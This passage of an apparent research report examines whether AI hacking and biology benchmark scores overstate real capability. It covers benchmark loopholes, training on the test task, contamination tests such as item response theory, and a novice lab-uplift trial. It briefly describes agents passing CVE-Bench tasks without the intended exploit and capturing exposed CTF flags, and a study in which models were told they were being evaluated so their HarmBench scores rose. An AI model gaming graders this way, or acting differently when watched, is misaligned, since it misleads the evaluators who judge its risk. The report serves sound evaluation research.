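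CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its review models became much more reliable once they had official write-ups of the intended solutions to compare with. CAISI also changed its tests so that agents do programming tasks offline and, on hacking tasks, can install software but visit only approved websites. The instructions for CVE-Bench now state that causing the required effect without exploiting the specified vulnerability counts as a failure.

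Blocking the internet entirely would remove more shortcuts, but it could also make a test less realistic. CAISI saw agents use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading software documentation, and a real attacker's agent would have the same access.

Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench fixed several loopholes. OpenAI still used version 1.0 to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so unless it closed the loopholes itself, the model may have used them in some of the attempts counted as successes. OpenAI set a stricter standard for its most open-ended hacking evaluation, in which a model searches for flaws in widely used software. A crash counts only as a lead, and stronger evidence requires a result that others can reproduce and proof of its effect from a system that the evaluators control.

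## Training aimed at the benchmark: when practice transfers and when it does not

A developer can raise a benchmark score by preparing the model for the test, even when the training data contains no test questions and the grader has no loopholes. The model might practice the format, for instance on multiple-choice questions from other exams, or practice on new tasks of the same kind, such as hacking puzzles from other competitions. A developer can also raise the score without changing the model by improving the agent setup (the instructions, tools and number of attempts the model gets).

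Training for a benchmark resembles studying for an exam, which is not usually considered cheating. A student who works through past exams may learn the subject, the examiners' habits, or some of each. An analyst who uses benchmark scores to estimate potential harm needs to know how much of a score gain would carry over to a real attack.

### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named this kind of preparation "training on the test task". They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It includes adding question-and-answer templates to the training data and choosing the mix of data that leads to the best benchmark scores. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much practice each model has had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore gave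 every model the same extra practice before comparing them.

They tested 56 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a language model into an assistant. They split them at November 2023, roughly when developers' reports began to mention such preparation. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted

*S* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*,

where *S* is the benchmark score, *C* is the computation used in training, *c* is the point at which models start to beat guessing, *α* is how fast scores rise after that, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

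The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 19.1 points on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The researchers then trained all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems, and tested them again. The older models improved far more, and the lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

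Practice could also create the lead artificially. Copies of the older models that received practice beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' real lead over the older ones. Giving both the copies and the originals further practice removed the difference.

Another experiment compared ordinary multiple choice with the cloze format, which does not list the options. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

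| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after shared practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that these models had mostly become better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more. The cloze format is a crude measure, as Chandak and colleagues found on mathematics problems, so it could have missed a real difference in knowledge. But the results of the shared practice also support the conclusion that the models had mostly improved at multiple choice.

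The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches both mathematics and the style of the exam. The older models may have caught up by learning something the newer ones had already learned. In that case, equal scores after practice would show that the lead was easy to reproduce, but the newer models' skill could still be real. The hacking studies are ambiguous in the same way.

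### Format practice on WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues applied the idea to the models they had trained on filtered data. They wanted to make sure that these models did badly on WMDP-Bio because they lacked the biology, not because the filter had also removed exam-style text. They trained two finished models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training questions, after using their biology filter on those documents too.

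The robust questions exclude those that three models could answer from the options alone. On these questions, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the score of the model with the weak filter rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them stayed at almost ten points, and both models got slightly worse at MMLU itself.

Similar practice helped the older models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments much more. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the difference to Flan, a collection of instructions and questions in many formats, which supplied 28.6 million documents for the last stage of their models' original training. More practice adds little once a model can handle the multiple-choice format.

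Many models released since 2024 have probably had that much practice, so format training is a weak explanation for their gains on WMDP-Bio. It could matter more in comparisons that include models from before late 2023. However, the check covered only two small models, and the practice questions were general ones with the biology removed. Synthetic questions about the topics in WMDP-Bio might raise scores much more, partly because they would teach the biology.

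### Practice on hacking puzzles

An agent that attempts CTF puzzles has more to learn than an exam-taker. It has to issue commands in the right form, make sense of long outputs and recognise when an approach has failed. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built practice material for these skills from 658 old puzzles in pwn.college, Arizona State University's teaching archive. They removed any task that also appeared in their test benchmarks and used a language model to set up a working environment for each remaining task.

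Two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the puzzles, sometimes with a public write-up as a hint. They captured the flag in 1,006 runs. The researchers kept at most two runs per puzzle and dropped very long ones, which left 486 runs on 274 puzzles. After deleting the hints, they trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate these runs.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, created training data without working puzzles. It used two copies of DeepSeek-V3 to act out the solution in each of 6,188 write-ups. One copy played the hacker and saw only what a competitor would see. The other played the computer and had the write-up and the flag, so it could invent plausible output and occasionally give a hint. This produced 9,464 simulated runs.

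Both studies tested on the same three CTF benchmarks. These are the results for the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters:

| Training | InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hacking practice | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| 486 CTF-Dojo runs | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| 9,464 Cyber-Zero runs | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |

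The CTF-Dojo paper reports gains of up to 11.6 points in its abstract, but its results and conclusion put the largest average gain at 9.9. A 9.9-point gain is about 32 more solved tasks, half of them from InterCode-CTF, whose puzzles come from a competition for high-school students. On Cybench, the rise from 5% to 17.5% is five more solved puzzles.

Some of these gains may be skill that the models already had. In the Cyber-Zero study, Zhuo and colleagues also trained SWE-agent-LM, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that other researchers had specialised for programming. The original 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scored 68.1% on InterCode-CTF. The programming version scored 34.1% before hacking practice and 71.4% after it, a gain of 37 points that left it only 3 points above the original. The programming training probably disrupted the way the model worked with the agent program, and the hacking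 practice repaired this, since programming training is unlikely to have erased half of the model's knowledge of hacking. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 34.1% to zero after programming training, then rose to 46.2% after hacking practice.

A fault like this makes a model's score too low, because the score reflects the model's trouble with the test as well as its skill. Practice that repairs the fault raises the score without inflating it. Qwen3-32B may have had a similar problem, since it solved fewer Cybench puzzles before training than the 14-billion-parameter version did.

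The main results of both studies cover only CTF puzzles. The models also practised in the style of EnIGMA, and the researchers tested them with an improved version of that agent program. He et al. warn that when training and test puzzles come from overlapping competitions, higher scores may reflect familiarity with the format rather than an ability to handle new situations. Cyber-Zero excluded from its training data every competition that appears in its test benchmarks. This is a stronger precaution than removing individual tasks, as CTF-Dojo did, but puzzles from separate competitions still share the CTF format. Zhuo et al. think that the Cyber-Zero training captured "fundamental cybersecurity reasoning patterns". It may have, but we can't tell from success on three sets of CTF tasks whether the models learned those patterns or became better only at CTFs.

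### What a captured flag rewards

CTF-Dojo accepted a run as training material if it captured the flag, and Milner and colleagues point out that nobody examined how the agent did it. If an agent came across the flag in an exposed file, its run counted as much as one that used a proper exploit. A model that imitates such runs may learn to search for exposed flags first, which would work on badly made puzzles, including those in the benchmarks. Real attackers also look for carelessly exposed passwords, so the habit has some use, but it is a small part of what a CTF is supposed to measure.

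CTF-Dojo deleted flags from the write-ups, varied details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts, and had the puzzles generate a new flag each time where possible. These steps make it harder for a model to succeed by copying or remembering a flag, but they do not stop an agent from finding one in plain view. Cyber-Zero had an extra check, in which a language model judged whether each run agreed with the write-up. That should reject more shortcuts, since a run that skips the exploit would not match the published solution. Without an audit of the runs, we can't tell how many shortcuts the models learned from.

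Developers can use a stricter reward when the task involves a known flaw in real software. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how developers trained the model of that name to write an input that triggers a particular bug, using tens of thousands of confirmed bugs from the OSS-Fuzz project. Large programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone is weak evidence that the input triggered the right bug. The developers therefore judged each attempt against the type of flaw and the place in the code where the program failed, both taken from the original bug report. This closes the kind of loophole that let agents pass CVE-Bench tasks by flooding a server.

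Triggering a bug in real software is closer to an attack than solving a puzzle is, though an attacker still has to turn the resulting crash into something useful. It is also the task in CyberGym, a public benchmark, so a high CyberGym score from a model trained on this task would need the same scrutiny as a high Cybench score from a model trained on CTFs.

### The same model with a different setup

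A score can also change while the model stays the same. In the CTFusion experiments, GPT-4.1's success rate on the old puzzles differed by five points between two agent programs. If the gap were larger, an analyst using a single curve to convert scores into probabilities of harm could get two quite different estimates for the same model.

When a model scores differently under two setups, it is better to use the score from the setup an attacker would have. If the higher-scoring setup helps with long tasks in general and anyone could copy it, the higher score is the relevant one. If it works only because someone designed it around the benchmark's puzzles, the extra points reflect an advantage specific to that benchmark. In comparisons of models from different years, a change of setup between the tests can look like a change in skill.

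### Attackers can practise too

A serious objection to discounting scores that come from practice is that an attacker could do the same training. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that tests of an unmodified model understate the risk for this reason. Hacking is well suited to self-improvement because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked, and successful attacks can earn enough to cover the cost of many failures.

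Wei and colleagues imagined an attacker with eight hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker had no help from outside experts or stronger models. They tried five ways to improve a hacking agent that ran on Qwen2.5-Coder:

- attempt each task repeatedly;
- allow more steps per attempt;
- have the model revise its instructions after each failure;
- train the model on its own successful runs;
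- have the model redesign the agent's workflow.

Before any improvements, the agent solved an average of about 21 of 36 InterCode-CTF test puzzles (58%) per attempt. Improvements within the budget could raise that to more than 29, a relative gain of over 40%. Revising the instructions worked best.

Much of this improvement came from having many attempts. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

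1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

The budget allowed up to 33 attempts per puzzle. With that many attempts, an agent that solves a puzzle one time in ten has a 97% chance of solving it at least once. An attacker analysing a program on their own computer can retry that often, but a login page that locks the account after a few failures prevents this. For such cases, Wei and colleagues count only single attempts.

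Their training experiment is closer to what developers do. The model practised on 54 other InterCode-CTF puzzles, and the researchers trained it on its 33 successful runs. It then did better on the test puzzles, whether it had one attempt or several. The process took about seven hours of processor time, including the final test, so an attacker needs little computing time to reproduce the sort of gain that CTF-Dojo achieved. But the practice and test puzzles came from the same high-school competition, so the result doesn't show that the attacker would get better at breaking into companies.

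The low cost also makes a newer model's higher score less alarming. If an attacker could have trained an older open model to the same level for $36, the newer model adds little danger beyond what was already available. The older model's score understated what an attacker could do with it. The comparison is different when the developer keeps a model's weights private, because most attackers can't retrain it. They can still change the setup and try repeatedly, but they benefit from further training only if the developer has done it.

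An attacker can also practise on something closer to the target than puzzles. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who studies a target, builds a copy of it and trains the agent on the copy. The danger then depends on how quickly the model improves with practice on that type of target, which a CTF score measures only indirectly. Evaluators could test this by giving models relevant practice before testing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do, although outsiders would need the model's weights or another way to train it.

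### Does practice transfer to other tasks?

Both sides of this argument depend on transfer, which is whether practice on one form of task improves performance on another. If training on puzzles also makes a model better at attacking networks, the gain is dangerous whoever did the training. An attacker gains nothing useful by repeating training that helps only with puzzles.

Researchers could test whether practice transfers by training one of two identical copies of a model on puzzles, then having both copies attempt fresh puzzles and an attack on a simulated company network. Suppose that among earlier models, ten extra points on the puzzles went with five extra points on the network. If the trained copy gains ten points on the puzzles and five on the network, puzzle gains still predict network gains as they did before. If it gains only one point on the network, most of its puzzle gain is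 specific to the benchmark. The untrained copy would need some familiarity with the agent program, or researchers could mistake the trained copy's better use of that program for new hacking skill. Reports of real operations can't replace this experiment, because they have no untrained copy for comparison.

Evidence suggests that transfer is uneven. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training specialised hacking models, compares versions of the same models on NYU CTF Bench before and after training aimed at programming. Some versions improved clearly and others got much worse, depending on whether the training examples taught the security reasoning that the puzzles require. This is consistent with the drop in SWE-agent-LM's scores after programming training, and with the limited transfer that Shibaev and colleagues found between types of programming task.

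It is also doubtful that knowledge gained in training carries over to action. Ovadia and colleagues raised their models' average accuracy on cybersecurity benchmarks by 13.1 points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger. Most of the tests were multiple choice, but the synthetic training text avoided that format, so exam practice is not the obvious explanation. The models probably learned more about security, but they may not have become better at attacks. Milner and colleagues report that the developers of CAIBench, a collection of more than 10,000 hacking and knowledge tasks, found that a model's security knowledge did not translate into an ability to attack or defend.

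Training on the later steps of an attack may help more. *Feyospace-v1* also reports a test on flaws in real software, graded by how far the model gets. Before training on exploits, the model could at best reproduce a flaw. Afterwards, in two cases involving V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, it gained limited control that an attacker could build on, but not full control. This is evidence that practice can improve a skill close to a real attack, though it comes from only two cases. The training covered the same kind of work as the test, so the result doesn't show that practice on puzzles would have the same effect.

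## Statistical tests that separate real gains from inflated ones

Most outside analysts can't retrain a model to see what transfers. They usually have only scores, sometimes with a list of the tasks each model solved. If there are enough tasks, they can use this data to detect inflation that affects some tasks more than others, but not inflation that affects every task equally.

### Old tasks and fresh tasks

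A model can have memorised only what was public before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. An evaluator can therefore compare its scores on tasks published before and after that date.

A gap between the two scores proves little by itself, because the fresh tasks may be harder. This was the problem when Lee and colleagues compared old puzzles with live competitions. A change in the gap from one model to the next is better evidence. If *O*₁ and *O*₂ are the two models' scores on the old tasks, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ their scores on the fresh ones, the change is

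Δ*G* = (*O*₂ − *O*₁) − (*F*₂ − *F*₁).

Here is an invented example:

| | Old tasks | Fresh tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Model 2 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |

Model 2 gained 30 points on the old tasks but 15 on the fresh ones, so Δ*G* is 15 points. If real skill raises both scores equally, Model 2 should have scored 55% on the old tasks, so its 70% is inflated by about 15 points.

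This assumes that the relative difficulty of the two sets is the same for both models. The assumption fails if Model 2 improved mainly at cryptography and the old set has more cryptography puzzles. It also fails if competition organisers have started to design puzzles that defeat AI agents.

Using percentages can break the assumption even when the tasks stay the same. Suppose the fresh tasks are somewhat harder, and no model has seen any of the tasks. A weak model might score 12% on the old set and 5% on the fresh set, while a stronger one scores 62% and 38%. The gap is 7 points for the weak model and 24 for the stronger one only because the weak model fails nearly everything. Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. On that scale, the gap is about 1 for both models. In the first example, using log-odds raises Model 2's expected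 score on the old tasks from 55% to 56%, so the conclusion barely changes.

The most useful old tasks appeared between the two models' training cutoffs, because only the newer model could have trained on them. The fresh tasks have to be newer than both cutoffs, and neither model should be able to look up the solutions during the test.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on programming problems from two public sites, Codeforces and Project Euler. On problems that predated the September 2021 cutoff, the models did better when the problem had a larger presence on GitHub, where programmers share code. There was no statistically significant association for later problems. Newer problems being harder would not obviously explain why the association disappeared at the cutoff, so this is fairly strong evidence of memorisation.

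Contamination can also change how models compare. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models estimated the probabilities of events, some of which had happened before the models' training cutoffs. The gap between cloud-hosted and locally run models was 35.8% on all the questions and 8.9% on the uncontaminated ones. Some of the uncontaminated questions were new, so the researchers recalculated the gap using only the uncontaminated questions from the original set, to check that a different mix of questions had not caused the change.

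Other studies found no drop after the cutoff. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources newer than their cutoffs as on older ones. But GPT-5.4 had only three such questions, and if the newer questions were easier, they could have hidden an effect of memorisation. *Test of Time* (2025) found stable accuracy over 26 months of synthesised mathematics and physics questions. This doesn't rule out that the models had read the underlying material, because writing questions after a model's training only ensures that it can't have memorised their wording.

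### The cutoff analysis in PentestEval

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the cutoff method to hacking in *PentestEval*. They built 12 vulnerable systems and divided an attack on each into stages to score each stage separately. They tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7. For each model, they separated tasks involving vulnerabilities disclosed before its cutoff from the rest.

They found no consistent advantage for the older vulnerabilities and concluded that exposure to public information had a limited effect. The averages below come from their published results for each model, on scales where 1 is the best score.

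| Stage | Disclosed before cutoff | Disclosed later or never | Models better on the older group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding possible weaknesses | 0.37 | 0.17 | 9 of 9 |
| Discarding those that don't apply | 0.58 | 0.49 | 7 of 9 |
| Choosing what to attack next | 0.45 | 0.31 | 7 of 9 |
| Writing an exploit that works | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0 of 9 |
| Repairing a faulty exploit | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1 of 9 |

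Results for older and newer weaknesses differed widely within stages, but in opposite directions. Every model found older weaknesses more easily, but was far better at writing working exploits for newer ones. Memorisation can't explain the second result, which suggests that the two groups contained different kinds of task.

The way the researchers formed the groups makes this likely. The systems contain 208 vulnerabilities listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, and 83 that are not listed there, including weak passwords and faulty settings. The researchers put all 83 in the second group for every model. For Claude 3.7, that group has 96 entries, only 13 of which are catalogued flaws disclosed after the model's cutoff, so the comparison is mostly between catalogued and uncatalogued weaknesses. Models also searched the web in the first stage, where a catalogue entry helps even a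 model that has not memorized the flaw.

The exploit-writing groups were probably small too. Six of the nine models scored a multiple of one seventh on the second group, so that group may have contained as few as seven tasks for them.

The PentestEval result is therefore weak evidence either way, but the same data might allow a better test. GPT-3.5's cutoff is September 2021 and Claude 3.7's is October 2024, and 123 of the catalogued vulnerabilities became public between those dates. If memory helps, Claude's lead over GPT-3.5 should be larger on tasks involving those 123 than on comparable tasks involving vulnerabilities that both models, or neither, could have read about.

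### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) uses more of the data than a cutoff comparison, because it takes account of which tasks each model solved. Education researchers developed it for exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the whole table of right and wrong answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a common version, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

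*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The task's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.

The theory predicts individual answers quite well. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, fitted it to the answers of 71 models to medical exam questions. They then predicted how models left out of the fit would answer questions also left out, and were right 83.3% of the time. At that accuracy, a single wrong prediction means little, but a long run of them is suspicious.

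A leaked task can produce such a surprise. Suppose a model has an ability of 2, and three tasks have difficulties of −1, 3 and 6, each with a discrimination of 1. The next model could score higher because its ability has risen to 3, or because it has a 30% chance of remembering the solution to any given task while its ability is still 2.

| Task | First model | Next model, more skilled | Next model, remembers 30% of solutions |
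|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Hard | 27% | 50% | 49% |
| Very hard | 2% | 5% | 31% |

Of the easy, hard, and very hard tasks, only the very hard one can distinguish the two explanations, because a genuine improvement of this size would hardly affect the score on it. GPT-5.2's successes on nearly impossible SWE-bench Verified tasks were a similar warning sign of an inflated score.

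Person-fit statistics turn this idea into a test. One adds up the log-probabilities of everything the model did,

*l* = Σ [*x* ln *P* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *P*)],

where *x* is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. Solving a task with a 2% chance of success contributes −3.9 to the total, whereas failing it contributes only −0.02. The analyst compares the total with the value expected for a model of that ability, and a result far below it means that the pattern of successes is improbable.

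An improbable pattern of results could have several causes. The model could have remembered solutions or found a loophole in the grader. It could also have a new skill that earlier models lacked, such as reading images, which makes some formerly hard tasks easy. To find out which, the analyst would need to check the logs of the surprising successes.

### When inflation looks like ability

Person-fit statistics can detect inflation only if it varies across tasks. Suppose practice with a benchmark's format helps a model on every task as much as an increase of *δ* in ability would. The formula then contains *θ* + *δ* − *b*, and we can estimate only the sum *θ* + *δ* from the data. A model with an ability of 2 and an inflation of 1 would produce the same results as an uninflated model with an ability of 3, however many tasks the benchmark had.

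Fonseca Rivera and colleagues inflated models' scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, by telling the models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, the instruction affected only one category of request or only requests containing a trigger phrase. Person-fit flagged at least 80% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When the instruction applied to every request, person-fit flagged only 35% of runs.

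The researchers caught most of the remaining cases by comparing each model with an earlier estimate of its own ability. Together, the two checks found 94–97% of the altered runs. But this comparison isn't possible for a newly released model, which has no earlier estimate. A new model is also expected to be more capable than its predecessor, so a jump in estimated ability isn't suspicious in itself.

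Contamination tends to be uneven, because some tasks have more public write-ups than others. A better agent program, extra attempts and training on many similar puzzles may raise scores more evenly across tasks. IRT is therefore better suited to finding contamination than to finding the effects of training aimed at the benchmark.

Even an uninflated ability estimate may measure the wrong ability. Ai2, a research institute, analysed several benchmarks with a version of IRT that allows for more than one ability, and found that WMDP results were more closely associated with general reasoning than with safety. According to a textbook on AI measurement from the Stanford AIMS Lab, establishing whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure requires evidence that "no purely statistical procedure can provide".

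A more practical difficulty is that hacking evaluations involve few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that an ordinary fit was unstable even with up to 192 models. They split their models in half and used one half to pick the 25 HarmBench questions that best discriminated between models. In the other half, those questions retained only 38% of their estimated discrimination. A statistical adjustment that discourages extreme estimates raised this to 76%.

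*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied IRT to Cybench, InterCode-CTF and other tests, but each main comparison included only seven or eight earlier models and eight newer ones. The paper also kept each task's difficulty fixed across model generations. Analysts need some fixed point to measure progress, but if solutions leak in the meantime, the tasks become easier for newer models and the calculation counts the difference as ability.

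### The RAND analysis of biology benchmarks

IRT also shows which tasks still provide information. The information a task gives about a model's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of success. With equal discrimination, a task that a model solves 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as one it solves half the time. A model that solves every task has no finite best estimate of ability, because a higher estimate always fits the results slightly better.

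*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, an August 2026 RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues, used item response theory (IRT) to examine what newer models could do that older ones could not. Many tasks were no longer informative, but others still separated the models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found a similar imbalance in WMDP-Bio, where the vast majority of questions carry little information and a small number of highly discriminating ones provide most of it.

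The RAND result is evidence against one form of decoupling, in which scores rise because models answer more trivial questions correctly while making no progress on difficult ones. The recent gains, whatever their cause, are in the part of the benchmarks that experts would worry about most. An analyst who attributed all of them to better test-taking would have to explain why they appear there.

But it is weaker evidence that the gains are real, because real skill and remembered solutions can both produce gains concentrated in hard tasks. Once models solve nearly all the easy tasks, most further gains have to come from the hard ones. In the invented example above, skill and memory each raised the success rate by more than 20 points on the hard task and by 3 points or less on the easy one.

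The link to real risk is also theoretical, since a model's success on a task doesn't show that a person could use its answer in a laboratory. The result would be stronger evidence of skill if models had improved as much on difficult private tasks as on public ones of similar difficulty, and had improved least on the hardest tasks.

Logs of models' work can help measure ability even after a benchmark is saturated. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a language model compared pairs of logs from two models on tasks that both had solved. The researchers used its judgements to predict ability on harder tasks, with about a fifth of the error they got from saturated scores alone. For hacking, the predictions got much worse when the researchers removed the models' reasoning or tool use. The method can fail when models start to work differently, as when judges from late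 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

### How many tasks a test needs

All these comparisons need a reasonable number of tasks. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/40), or about 8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two sets of 40 tasks is √2 times as large, about 11 points. An inflation of 10 points is therefore smaller than one standard error. An analyst who requires a difference of about two standard errors before ruling out chance would detect that inflation only about one time in seven.

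With 200 tasks in each set, an inflation of 10 points would equal two standard errors, but the analyst would still miss it about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly 390 tasks per set. The five live competitions that Lee and colleagues entered had 176 tasks in total.

Running the same tasks again reduces the uncertainty that comes from chance in each run, but not the uncertainty that comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Suppose that, of a total variance of 0.25 per task, 0.10 comes from chance between runs and 0.15 from differences between tasks. Ten runs of each task would reduce the standard error for 40 tasks from 7.9 points to √((0.15 + 0.10/10)/40), or 6.3 points.

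The change in the gap between old and fresh tasks is harder to measure, because it involves four scores. In the example with Models 1 and 2, Δ*G* was 15 points. With 40 tasks in each set, its standard error would also be about 15 points if the four scores were independent. The true standard error would probably be somewhat smaller, because both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. Even so, a change that looked large in the table could easily be due to chance.

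Testing many models makes a false alarm more likely. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared models' scores on mathematics problems with their scores on reworded versions, which keeps the difficulty almost constant. o1-mini showed a deviation of 4.0 points, with a margin of 3.6. This would be statistically significant by itself, but it was not after the researchers corrected for having tested 12 models. If 12 uncontaminated models each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one.

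### When a gain counts as inflated

If Models 1 and 2 had attempted 400 tasks in each set and got the same scores, the standard error of Δ*G* would fall to about 5 points, and a change of 15 points would be hard to attribute to chance. Before calling the gain inflated, the analyst should check that the result holds on the log-odds scale and within each type of puzzle. If the gain is inflated, the excess should be largest on tasks published between the two models' cutoffs, and larger on tasks with many public solutions than on tasks with few. It should also include very hard old tasks that the newer model solves even though it still fails their fresh equivalents. If the logs of the surprising successes also contained remembered or copied flags, the case for inflation would be very strong.

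If a model gains as much on fresh capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles as on old ones, substantial memorisation is unlikely. But practice with CTFs could still inflate the score, because it helps with new puzzles as much as old ones. Detecting this inflation would require results on hacking tasks that are not puzzles, such as an attack on a simulated network.

The evidence for Model 2 points to memorisation, but the analyst could keep using the benchmark with a corrected score. Model 2's gain on the fresh tasks implies that, without memorisation, it would have scored about 56% on the old ones instead of 70%. The lower figure is better to use with a score-to-harm mapping based on models like Model 1.

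## Benchmark scores compared with laboratory trials and real cyber operations

Statistical checks compare scores with other scores, so they can expose memorised answers but can't show whether a benchmark has any connection with real attacks. Researchers have to measure the target skill itself to find that out, for instance by giving beginners a model and a laboratory and counting how many finish the work. Memorised benchmark answers aren't enough to keep cells alive or break into a company's network, so success at tasks like these is the strongest evidence that a score reflects skill.

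A single comparison of benchmark scores with real performance can reveal a gap, such as a model that outscores virologists but hardly helps a beginner. That gap may have existed since the benchmark's release. Decoupling is a change in the gap, so detecting it takes at least three measurements of real performance: one without AI, one with an early generation of models and one with a later generation. Researchers can then check whether real success rose less per benchmark point between the second and third measurements than between the first and second. In biology, they have made the first two measurements.

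### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised laboratory trial of AI assistance so far. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools, which the researchers blocked.

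The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three of these, the core tasks, modeled the route from a genetic sequence to a virus: keeping human cells alive and dividing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

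The researchers chose the models for their results on VCT and similar benchmarks, and the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The trial is therefore a fairly direct check on what a high VCT score meant for a beginner in 2025. The success rates for single tasks come from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

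| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

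Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that AI would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of almost 22 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the actual difference runs from −9 to +6 points, so the trial rules out an absolute gain that large. It does not rule out the relative increase they had assumed, a factor of 2.1. If AI had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and superforecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues had also expected a larger effect.

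Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combines all five tasks and allows for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. They did not plan this analysis in advance, which is a reason for caution, but it is a better guide to the size of the effect than the nine completions because it uses far more of the data.

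The group with AI also got further. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step in 21 cases. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

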